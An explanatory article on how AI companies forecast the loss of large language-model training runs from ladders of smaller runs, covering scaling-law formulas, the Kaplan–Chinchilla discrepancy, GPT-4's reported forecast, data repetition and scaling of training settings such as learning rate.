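# Forecasting the results of larger AI training runs, and what such forecasts decide inside AI companies

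## What is forecast when a training run is forecast

A training run is one complete training of a model, from random starting values to the finished system. Before an AI company commits to a very large run, its researchers usually train a series of much smaller models and extrapolate from the results to estimate how good the large model will be. The method relies little on theory. Researchers fit a curve to the small models' results and extend it, and for some measures of quality the large model's result falls close to the curve. These forecasts inform decisions about money and chips and, since late 2026, proposals to limit how far companies scale.

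### Tokens, compute and loss

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the 16 billion words in their collection of web pages came to about 23 billion tokens. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, random at the start) to give a little more probability to the token that actually came next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store.

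Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a run uses. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. The rule holds for a dense model, in which every parameter works on every token. The largest models in the 2020 study had 1.5 billion parameters, and the default schedule was 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each, or about 131 billion tokens. Multiplied out, 6 × 1.5 billion × 131 billion is about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, two weeks' work for a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Runs have grown enormously since. Sam McCandlish, who led that study with Jared Kaplan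 and is now Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less, according to the Chinese AI news site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Even so, that ceiling is some 85,000 times the worked figure.

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text that the researchers kept out of training. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A model scores 0.69 on a token it gave a probability of one half, and 4.6 on a token it gave one in a hundred. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. A loss figure means little unless the text is known, because a model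 will score differently on novels and on computer code. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, also warns that some of the constants in its formulas depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning.

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a reward. The reward may come from human preferences, as it did for GPT-4, or from a check on whether a program runs or a sum is right. Kaplan, writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. His example, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1. They have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability,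 so even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have predicted the difference.

### A conditional statement about one recipe

A forecast of a training run, in the strict sense, states roughly what result a given recipe will produce on a given measure with a given amount of compute. The recipe is the full rule that fixes the architecture, the data mix, the optimiser (the algorithm that turns errors into adjustments of the parameters) and the other settings at every scale. The rule must stay the same, though it may prescribe a different learning rate for a large model than for a small one. The evidence is a ladder, a series of small runs of increasing size that all follow the rule. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-4, extrapolating from small models trained with what its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls "the same methodology".

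A forecast also has to specify the measure being predicted. This can be the loss, a benchmark score, or a score after reinforcement learning, and success in forecasting one is weak evidence of success in forecasting another. A forecast does not imply that the recipe is good or that the company will go through with the run.

People also use "forecasting AI progress" to mean extending a trend over calendar time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks time horizons, meaning how long tasks can get, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them, before models fail too often. Extending either trend gives a forecast for the whole field at some date,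 without specifying a training recipe, a compute budget or a company.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) suggest that release date works as a predictor because it reflects both training compute and better algorithms, which have grown together. They tested six methods on 38 past models, using earlier models to predict the benchmark scores of later leading ones. The best method based on release date had a typical error of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 10.5 for the best method based on compute. The comparison is noisy because few models count as leading at any moment, but the direction makes sense, since a law fitted to one family of models misses the algorithmic advances of the next. Outsiders often have to rely on release date anyway, because companies no longer publish the training compute of most leading models.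 A forecast that combines the effects of compute and algorithms may be enough for a government planning two years ahead, but a company deciding whether to spend ten times more on its existing recipe needs to know the effect of compute alone.

The contents of the bundle can also change without warning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration of the index to April 2024, and notes a 40% acceleration of METR's time horizons that October. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), breaks the index down by company and finds that only OpenAI sped up then. Anthropic's trend steepened only in late 2025. On this reading, the industry trend changed slope because one company changed its training method and took the lead. nostalgebraist admits that the data are sparse. But if the reading is right,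 neither a scaling ladder for the older recipe nor an extrapolation from the earlier points would have predicted the change.

Two other kinds of prediction differ from forecasts for a fixed recipe. One is that a new recipe will beat the current one at full scale, which concerns the gap between two curves and requires evidence about both. The other is a model's release date, which depends on chip deliveries, safety tests and commercial timing as well as on the model. The charts that Anthropic published in December 2026 include three internal models, dated August, September and November, and 机器之心 noted that the company had released none of them. Even an exact forecast of their losses would not have been enough to predict whether or when they would be released.

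### When everything changes at once

A new model rarely differs from its predecessor only in scale. Suppose a company's last model reached a loss of 3.00, and the next one reaches 2.50 with ten times the compute, a cleaner data mix and a new optimiser. A forecast that assumed a fixed recipe could have predicted only the part of that improvement that came from the extra compute.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, provided the researchers divided the compute well between model size and data. If the old recipe in this invented case follows the same rule, it would have reached a loss of 2.67 at the new scale. The company could therefore have forecast 0.33 of the 0.50 drop before anyone had thought of the new data or the new optimiser. The other 0.17 came from the change of recipe. To reach the same loss with the old recipe, the company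 would have needed nearly four times the compute of the larger run.

Once the new recipe exists, the team can train a new ladder with the new data and optimiser. 2.50 then becomes a proper target, because the forecast now holds the new recipe fixed. No ladder could have supplied the new recipe itself. A forecaster who extended the old curve a year earlier would have predicted 2.67, which was correct for the old recipe, even though the company's next model came out well below it.

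The 0.17 combines the effects of the data and the optimiser, and separating them takes more small runs, each with one change. The shares also depend on which change is counted first. If the new recipe is applied first, at the old compute and with the same fourfold saving, it accounts for 0.19 and the added compute for 0.31. The difference is small here, but it grows if the new recipe's advantage widens or shrinks with scale. The cleaner data may also resemble the test text more closely, which could explain part of the drop in measured loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss on unfamiliar kinds of text was higher than its loss on familiar text by a roughly constant amount.

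Outsiders often assume what the training recipe will be. One forecaster predicted GPT-4's performance from what was known about GPT-3 and similar models, explicitly assuming that GPT-4 would contain no significant algorithmic advance. In the *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, the same forecaster judged the predictions of loss and some capabilities fairly accurate. That may be right, but OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's architecture nor its training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the assumption was correct or was offset by another error.

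OpenAI's loss figures illustrate the problem. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR with Tom Cunningham, plots the losses of OpenAI's models by release date, all measured on one fixed set of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) proposed a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research in one model and used its spare compute for several scale-ups in quick succession. The commenter offers this as the default hypothesis, without claiming to know it is true. A plot of loss against release date cannot separate the effect of the scale-ups from that of the research. If the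 explanation is true, OpenAI could have used a ladder to forecast the effect of the scale-ups, but could have forecast the effect of the research only after it had included it in a recipe.

Separating them requires access to a company's records. METR had some access at Anthropic, where a small team spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 reviewing data that included training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment, which found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. A fixed-recipe curve makes this kind of split possible, but the result here was rough. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR thought most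 informative.

### From Baidu to GPT-4

The idea that error falls along a smooth curve is older than modern language models. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, traces it at least to Banko and Brill, who in 2001 saw errors on a word-choice task decline regularly as they added text. The first broad test was *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), in which Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They roughly doubled the data at each step and used about 50 years' worth of GPU time in all. In each field, error followed a power law: each doubling of the data cut error by about the same fraction. The slopes were much shallower than theory had predicted, so researchers had to measure them. Better architectures lowered the whole curve without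 changing its slope. The paper already contains most of the fixed-recipe programme. It describes architecture research as dependent on "unreliable epiphany" and adding data and compute as more controllable, and it proposes using the curves to estimate how much data and compute a given accuracy would require.

Kaplan and colleagues applied the method to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and added model size and compute to the quantities on the horizontal axis. Some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Three years later OpenAI published a forecast of GPT-4's final loss alongside the actual result. It had made the forecast from models trained with a small fraction of GPT-4's compute, and it reported a close match. This is OpenAI's own account, published after the result was known. Still, it showed a company using the method on a flagship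 product. OpenAI's stated reason was that extensive tuning of the model itself is not feasible for a run of that size.

That reason has grown stronger. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that sum covers far more than one run. A researcher with a small model can train it twenty times and keep the best settings. The largest run gets one attempt, so its settings and any estimate of the likely error have to come from the ladder. The AI researcher Sam Bowman, quoted in Willison (2023), called this kind of prediction a powerful tool for driving investment, because it lets teams propose projects costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the result will be valuable.

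A single attempt also limits what the company can learn afterwards. It never sees what the rejected recipe would have done at full scale, and one accurate forecast is weak evidence that the method is reliable. A miss is even harder to interpret, because a loss above the predicted curve may come from a fault in the training or in the curve itself. When some of the language models at Baidu drifted off the power law, Hestness and colleagues took it as a sign of poor settings, retuned them, and usually recovered much of the gap. They could do that because their runs were cheap enough to repeat. On the largest runs, the company has to decide where the fault lies while training is still under way.

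## Predicting the loss of a larger run

Researchers mostly use one of two formulas to predict the loss of a large run from a ladder of smaller runs. The first uses compute alone. The second takes model size and the amount of data as separate inputs, so a company can also use it to decide how large a model to train with the compute it has.

### The formulas

The simpler formula is

L(C) = aC^b + c,

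where L is the predicted loss, C the training compute and b a negative number. The constant c is the irreducible loss, the level that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. The rest, aC^b, shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in compute. If b is −0.15, ten times the compute removes about 29% of the reducible loss, and the next tenfold removes 29% of what is left. Kaplan and colleagues used the same kind of curve without c. They recognised that the loss would have to level off before it reached zero, but saw no sign of this in their own runs.

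Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated size from data. They worked at DeepMind, and their formula often goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and E corresponds to c. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text. Such text is not fully predictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. The exponents determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Because the formula adds the terms, more data cannot reduce the loss that comes from having too few parameters.

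A theoretical argument supports dividing the loss this way, but the constants come from measurement. Theory for much simpler networks suggests exponents of about one half, while the fit gave 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. Researchers can't observe E directly, so they infer it from how the small models' losses bend away from a pure power law, and small changes in that bend greatly change the estimate.

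### Splitting a compute budget

Weng, in *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, describes scaling laws as being, at their core, about how to divide compute between model size and data. The formula for L(N, D) makes this a short exercise in calculus. Compute is about 6ND, so a fixed budget C leaves D = C/(6N), and the loss becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.

A larger N shrinks the size term and raises the data term, because a larger model can afford fewer tokens. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying through by N gives the condition for the best split:

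αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

One per cent more parameters removes about α per cent of the size term. One per cent more tokens removes about β per cent of the data term, and costs the same amount of compute. At the best split the two savings are equal. Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both N and D should grow as the square root of compute, so a compute budget 100 times larger should be spent on ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. If β is smaller than α, the loss due to limited data falls more slowly, and a larger share of new compute should go to tokens. With the best N and D substituted into the formula, the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The fuller formula therefore reduces to the compute-only one when a company always splits its compute well between parameters and tokens.

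### From the ladder to a forecast

A forecast starts with the choice of smaller runs to fit. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Varying both size and data matters because if every run uses twenty tokens per parameter, the two rise together and the fit can hardly separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that formulas fitted to such runs predict loss badly at other ratios, where Hoffmann's explained on average 78% of the variation and Kaplan's only 50%.

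The researchers then train each model and record its final loss. The recipe must include sensible settings for each size, and choosing them is a separate problem. The planned length of a run also affects the loss. Training algorithms usually make small adjustments to the parameters at first, increase the size of the adjustments during a warm-up, and reduce it again towards the end. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model stopped partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned for that length.

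A program fits the curve by searching for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, so that a 1% error counts the same at every scale. They also used the Huber loss, which penalises small errors by their square but large ones only in proportion, and so limits the effect of a few odd runs. Because such a search can get stuck on a mediocre answer, they started it from each of 4,500 combinations of constants on a grid and kept the best result. The procedure has become standard, although *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the limits and spacing of the grid are entirely heuristic.

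To extrapolate, the forecaster only has to put the planned N and D into the formula. Estimating a reliable error range is harder. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws runs at random from the ladder, with repeats, until there are as many as before, and then fits the formula again. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the constants vary. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did it 4,000 times with data that they had recovered from one of Hoffmann's charts by reading the position and colour of each dot. They estimated E at 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03, and each exponent had a standard error of 0.02.

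Hoffmann and colleagues had reported a far narrower range. Their fitted formula implied that the best model size grows as C^a, with a between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors traced the fault to the fitting program, which averaged the errors when it should have summed them. This made the values so small that the program stopped early, both in the original fit and in the bootstrap, and the constants barely moved from their starting values.

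Even a bootstrap that works properly assumes the formula is correct. It measures how much the forecast depends on which runs were on the ladder, but not whether the curve keeps its shape at larger scales. A forecaster can get some evidence on that by leaving the largest runs out of the fit and comparing its predictions with their actual losses.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split without the full formula. In a fixed-compute profile, or IsoFLOP profile, researchers train several models of different sizes, each with the same compute budget, so smaller models train on more tokens. As model size increases, the final loss falls and then rises, and its lowest point marks the best size for that budget. Hoffmann and colleagues made nine such profiles, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, fitted a parabola to each, and fitted a power law to the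 lowest points. The best size grew as C^0.49. A separate method, which used the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute, gave C^0.50.

A parabola is convenient to fit, but the real loss curve need not be symmetrical. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed that fitting a parabola biases the estimate even on noise-free artificial data. When they applied the method to the published profiles for Meta's Llama 3, the bias led to a model somewhat too small for its compute budget, which they estimated would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million.

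The disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues, who found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, was much larger. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and trained it on 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would have multiplied both by about 3.2. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the earlier rule gives a model about five times larger than the later one does. Companies had largely followed the earlier rule. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

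DeepMind tested its new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla did better on nearly every measure, scoring 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. This directly tested how to split compute between model size and training data, but it compared only one pair of large runs, which also differed in their optimiser and slightly in their data.

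Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the gap on Kaplan's fixed schedule, which was set for about 130 billion tokens however long a model actually needed to train. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with more than 900 runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's result, using the raw exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before a correction for batch size, and then changed one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the results were:

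| Change, added to those above it | Exponent for the best model size | Fit to a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's set-up | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Match the schedule to each run's length | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no final decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

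The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the smallest models it does most of the arithmetic, so leaving it out understated their compute by up to 90%. The warm-up was so long that some small models would have reached their best use of compute before it ended, so they had to train on more tokens than they should have needed. Hoffmann and colleagues had thought it essential to match the learning-rate schedule to the length of the run, but doing so made little difference.

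Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers and make up a large share of a small model but a negligible share of a large one. Pearce and Song generated artificial losses from a Hoffmann-type law, restricted them to Kaplan's model sizes, left out the embeddings, and recovered exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They found that the optimisation scheme had little effect, whereas Porian and colleagues found a substantial one. Pearce and Song's experiments used models of under 5 million parameters, so the larger study deserves more weight on that point. Both studies support an exponent of about one half, and both indicate that the schedule explains little of the difference from Kaplan's result. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal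 Scaling* (2025) also found that Hoffmann's guidance held up after several changes to the original analysis.

The right-hand column of the table is the most worrying for forecasting. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line when the exponent was badly wrong, and slightly less so after two of the errors had been removed. A systematic mistake that grows or shrinks smoothly with scale changes the slope of the line without scattering the points, so a good fit does little to rule it out. The mistake also wasted compute, since by the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later fitted, a run that divided its compute well between model size and training data would have needed only about half of Gopher's compute to reach the same loss.

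### One run under two sets of constants

The formula for L(N, D) exists in two well-known versions. The constants printed in the 2022 paper give

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The printed constants and the refit predict similar losses over much of the range of training runs, even though the constants look very different, because the refit's larger exponent nearly cancels the effect of its larger B. For a model with one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the printed constants give a loss of 2.386 and the refit gives 2.372.

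Chinchilla is further out, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Both figures are more than four times the largest among the recovered runs, which extend to 16.2 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026). The printed constants give a predicted loss of 1.937, the sum of 1.69, a size term of 0.0835 and a data term of 0.1632. The refit gives 1.974, the sum of 1.8172, a size term of 0.0815 and a data term of 0.0752.

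Suppose a company has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly, so that parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.16. In the printed version, the size term falls to 0.0564 and the data term to 0.1182. The same steps give the rest of the table.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Printed constants | Refit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 | 0.04 |
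| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 1.921 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 1.863 | 0.09 |

The gap keeps growing because the two curves level off at different losses, 1.69 and 1.82. It still looks small in units of loss, but it corresponds to a large difference in compute. A company that wanted a loss of about 1.86 would expect to need ten times Chinchilla's compute using the printed constants and a thousand times using the refit.

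Some of the difference comes from rounding. The source files of the 2022 paper contain more precise values, including a data exponent of 0.2849 where the paper prints 0.28, and at Chinchilla's scale that change alters the data term by about 15%. With the unrounded constants, the three losses are 1.921, 1.854 and 1.773. These constants match the recovered data much better than the rounded ones do, but the losses they give are even further from the refit's. A company could correct a constant offset after its first large run, but the curves also differ in slope. Between Chinchilla's compute and a thousand times as much, loss falls by 0.159 with the printed constants and by 0.111 with the refit.

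The versions also imply different models for Chinchilla's budget. The unrounded original constants give about 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, while the refit gives about 73 billion and 1.3 trillion. Chinchilla's actual size is close to the refit's figure because DeepMind had relied on its other two methods, which the early stopping did not affect. For runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues still consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit.

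### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss with the simpler formula, L(C) = aC^b + c, which it fitted to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any of the run's partial results, and reported a close match. OpenAI measured the loss on its large internal codebase, which was not in the training set. It preferred loss because loss tends to be less noisy than other measures across different amounts of compute. OpenAI also forecast some of GPT-4's results on programming problems, which are harder to predict.

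Private code is a good choice of test text because a model cannot have memorised what was never in its training data. OpenAI also made the forecast too early to cheat in the easiest way, by watching the first part of the loss curve and extending it. But the forecast came after the launch, so it does not show that OpenAI relied on it when deciding whether to go ahead. Outsiders also cannot check when OpenAI made the forecast or whether it made others that were wrong.

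OpenAI never disclosed the fitted values of a, b and c, an error range, or a figure for the size of the miss. In its technical report, it also withheld the architecture, training compute, hardware, data construction and training method, citing competition and safety. The chart shows the other models' compute as fractions of GPT-4's, which is set to 1. *(Mis)Fitting* contains a checklist of details needed to reproduce a scaling law, including the range of model sizes and the fitting objective, and OpenAI's account omits many of them.

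The missing number matters because loss falls so slowly at high compute. On the refit of Hoffmann's data, a tenfold increase from Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by only 0.053. An error of that size would look like a near hit on a chart covering many orders of magnitude, yet it would equal the effect of using ten times the compute. OpenAI's chart does show that the curve held over at least a ten-thousand-fold increase in compute, but not whether the forecast was precise enough to choose between one run and another three times larger.

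### What spoils a fit

The most obvious fault is ending the ladder of smaller runs too early. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their best runs, the slopes differed because the frontier curves slightly. They left that curvature out of their main analysis and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. How well the runs cover different combinations of model size and token count matters as much as how far the ladder extends. In tests reported in *Skaling* (2026), Hoffmann's formula had about four times the error on the most distant runs when it was fitted to a thin, L-shaped selection of sizes and token counts instead of the full grid. A rival formula that links size and data more closely did far better on the thin selection, so part of the error came from the form of Hoffmann's formula.

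Misjudging the irreducible loss can do more damage, because a short ladder may barely show that there is one. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the refit implies that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 13%, close to the 11% that Kaplan and colleagues measured on small models. At Chinchilla's compute, the same tenfold increase lowers it by less than 3%. A pure power law, with no floor, drawn through the refit's values at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP would predict a loss of 1.53 at Chinchilla's compute, where the refit gives 1.97. That prediction is even below the refit's floor of 1.82, which no amount of compute could reach.

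Random variation between runs also limits how accurate a forecast can be. Two runs with the same recipe but different random starting values, or seeds, finish with slightly different losses. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collected the losses of 485 published models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, each time predicting the losses of the largest models from those of smaller ones. Changing only the seed changed the loss by up to about 4%, and the best predictions typically had an error of about 4% as well. Assuming that the large model would only equal the best small one gave an average error of 18%.

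An error of four per cent is still large for the decisions considered here, because it exceeds the refit's predicted gain from using ten times Chinchilla's compute. A company that designs a series of smaller runs for forecasting can probably do better than researchers who gather other people's runs, and the GPT-4 chart suggests that OpenAI did. But the four per cent error shows that forecasts can be less accurate than the smooth lines in papers from single laboratories imply.

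Choshen and colleagues also conclude from the collection that five models, which can be small, are a safe minimum for a ladder. Larger models usually improve the forecast because they are closer in size to the target run, but one unlucky run among the largest can skew the curve, and the researchers found no reliable way to spot it in advance. They suggest training more models of different sizes instead of repeating one size with new seeds. Including losses recorded during training, not just at the end, improved the fits considerably, as long as the first 10 billion tokens of each run were left out. Leaving out those tokens cut the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10% for some model families, including Meta's OPT.

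Borrowing constants from another family of models sometimes works and sometimes fails badly. With size constants taken from earlier research, checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model predicted the loss of the seven-billion-parameter version to within 1%. For OPT, the same method's prediction for the 175-billion-parameter model was off by 37% when based on an 8.7-billion-parameter model, and by 15% even when based on a 30-billion-parameter one.

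### When the text runs out

Hoffmann's formula assumes that every token is new, and all the runs used to fit it made less than one full pass, or epoch, through the dataset. Chinchilla departed slightly from this assumption, since its 1.4 trillion tokens included about 3.4 passes through Wikipedia. Avoiding repetition is much harder in larger runs. A compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens by Hoffmann's estimate, and the thousandfold run in the worked example would need 44 trillion.

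A company that lacks that much good text can repeat what it has, but the formula then counts the tenth reading of a page as a new page. A model learns less from repeated text, and a large model may begin to memorise it, which raises its loss on unseen text. Choshen and colleagues found traces of this in their collection. In most families the constants B and β followed one common relationship, and several of the exceptions had been trained on multiple passes through the same data. A ladder of single-pass runs is therefore of little use for predicting the loss of a large run that repeats its data, so the small runs have to repeat theirs too.

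The research company Q Labs has built such a ladder. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) fit a law with four inputs: the number of unique tokens, the model size, the number of epochs, and the number of models whose predictions are averaged in an ensemble. They add to Hoffmann's terms a penalty for overfitting, which grows with repetition and model size, and a bonus for ensembling. They also raise the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising, as models get larger and repeat their data more. This keeps the loss falling as compute is added on the same text, whereas older rules that hold weight decay fixed eventually make it rise.

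Vegesna and colleagues tested their rule for the training settings at 16 times the compute they had used to fit it, and came within 0.01 of the best loss along every dimension they tried. This is good evidence that the rule holds when extrapolated by a factor of 16. They then extrapolated it to a dataset of 5 trillion tokens and a budget of 10²⁹ FLOP. For that much text, Hoffmann's rule of twenty tokens per parameter gives 250 billion parameters. Their rule gives about 7,000 times as many, a total of nearly two quadrillion across the ensemble.

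This claim extrapolates far beyond the test. One of the published fits for weight decay uses 50 million unique tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the 5 trillion in the extrapolation, and 10²⁹ FLOP is a thousand times the ceiling that McCandlish gave for most of the Claude models of 2026. The law also has fourteen constants, compared with five in Hoffmann's. Two fits of Hoffmann's simpler formula to largely the same runs gave estimates of the compute needed for one modest target that differed by a factor of a hundred. The successful test at 16 times the compute measured how close the chosen settings came to the best available loss, not whether the law had found the best model size at a budget many orders of magnitude larger. Experiments support the general advice that a company short of text should train larger models with stronger weight decay and repeat its data, but the figure of 7,000 depends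 on every exponent staying the same across a range in which nobody has trained a model.

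## Holding the recipe fixed while the scale grows

A scaling law applies to a larger run only if that run follows the same recipe as the small ones. The recipe is a fixed rule that takes a compute budget and returns the model's shape, the number of training tokens and every optimiser setting. The rule has to return different settings at different scales, because a learning rate that suits a model with 100 million parameters can make training fail at 100 billion. The company can't find those settings by tuning the large model, because it can afford only one attempt. Two people who apply the rule to an untried budget should arrive at the same configuration.

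### Why the settings have to change

The learning rate determines how far the optimiser moves the parameters at each step. The batch size is the number of tokens it averages over before each step, and initialisation is the choice of the parameters' random starting values. The best choice for each depends on scale, and simple arithmetic on a model's width shows why.

Each unit in a layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. At the start the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Giving the starting weights a spread proportional to 1/√n keeps the sum about the same size in wide and narrow models. Marin, an open project that publishes its code, data recipes and training logs, does this in its largest model. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives the standard deviation as 0.5/√n, or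 about 0.006 at that model's width of 6,144.

Training upsets the cancellation because Adam, the most widely used optimiser, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate in whichever direction reduces the error. The n changes therefore push the sum the same way, so their combined effect grows as n. If researchers quadruple the width and keep the learning rate, each step changes the unit's output about four times as much. The learning rate in such a layer therefore has to fall as 1/n. The layer that looks up a list of numbers for each token doesn't sum over the width, so its learning rate can stay the same.

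The maximal update parameterisation, or µP, turns this reasoning into a rule for each kind of layer. Researchers tune the learning rate on a narrow model, where a run takes little compute, then use the rule to convert it for a wide one. The original µP covers only width. Successors such as Complete(d)P extend the transfer to depth, batch size and the length of the run.

Other teams measure the best settings instead of deriving them. They train many small models at different learning rates, note which works best at each size, and fit a power law to the winners. For Marin's recent models, Dial gives

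learning rate = 0.0876 × T^−0.346 × n^−0.345 × √b,

where T is the number of training tokens, n the width and b the number of tokens in a batch. Doubling the width lowers the learning rate by 21%, and training on ten times as many tokens lowers it by 55%. A batch four times larger doubles it, since averaging over more text makes each step less noisy. The exponents belong to that recipe only. Marin's optimiser also holds the overall size of most weight matrices constant, so the exponent for width is not comparable with µP's −1.

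Which approach is better remains unsettled, even within one project. In an earlier experiment on scaling laws, Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* judged µP "not worth it compared to our heuristic version". Marin later used a method developed from µP for its Delphi models, then a fitted rule for the models after that. There is a theoretical reason to expect a derived rule to hold outside the tested range, but only if its assumptions also hold there. A fitted rule can capture effects that the theory leaves out, but it too must be extrapolated, so a team that uses one to forecast a large run relies on two fitted curves, one for the settings and one for the loss.

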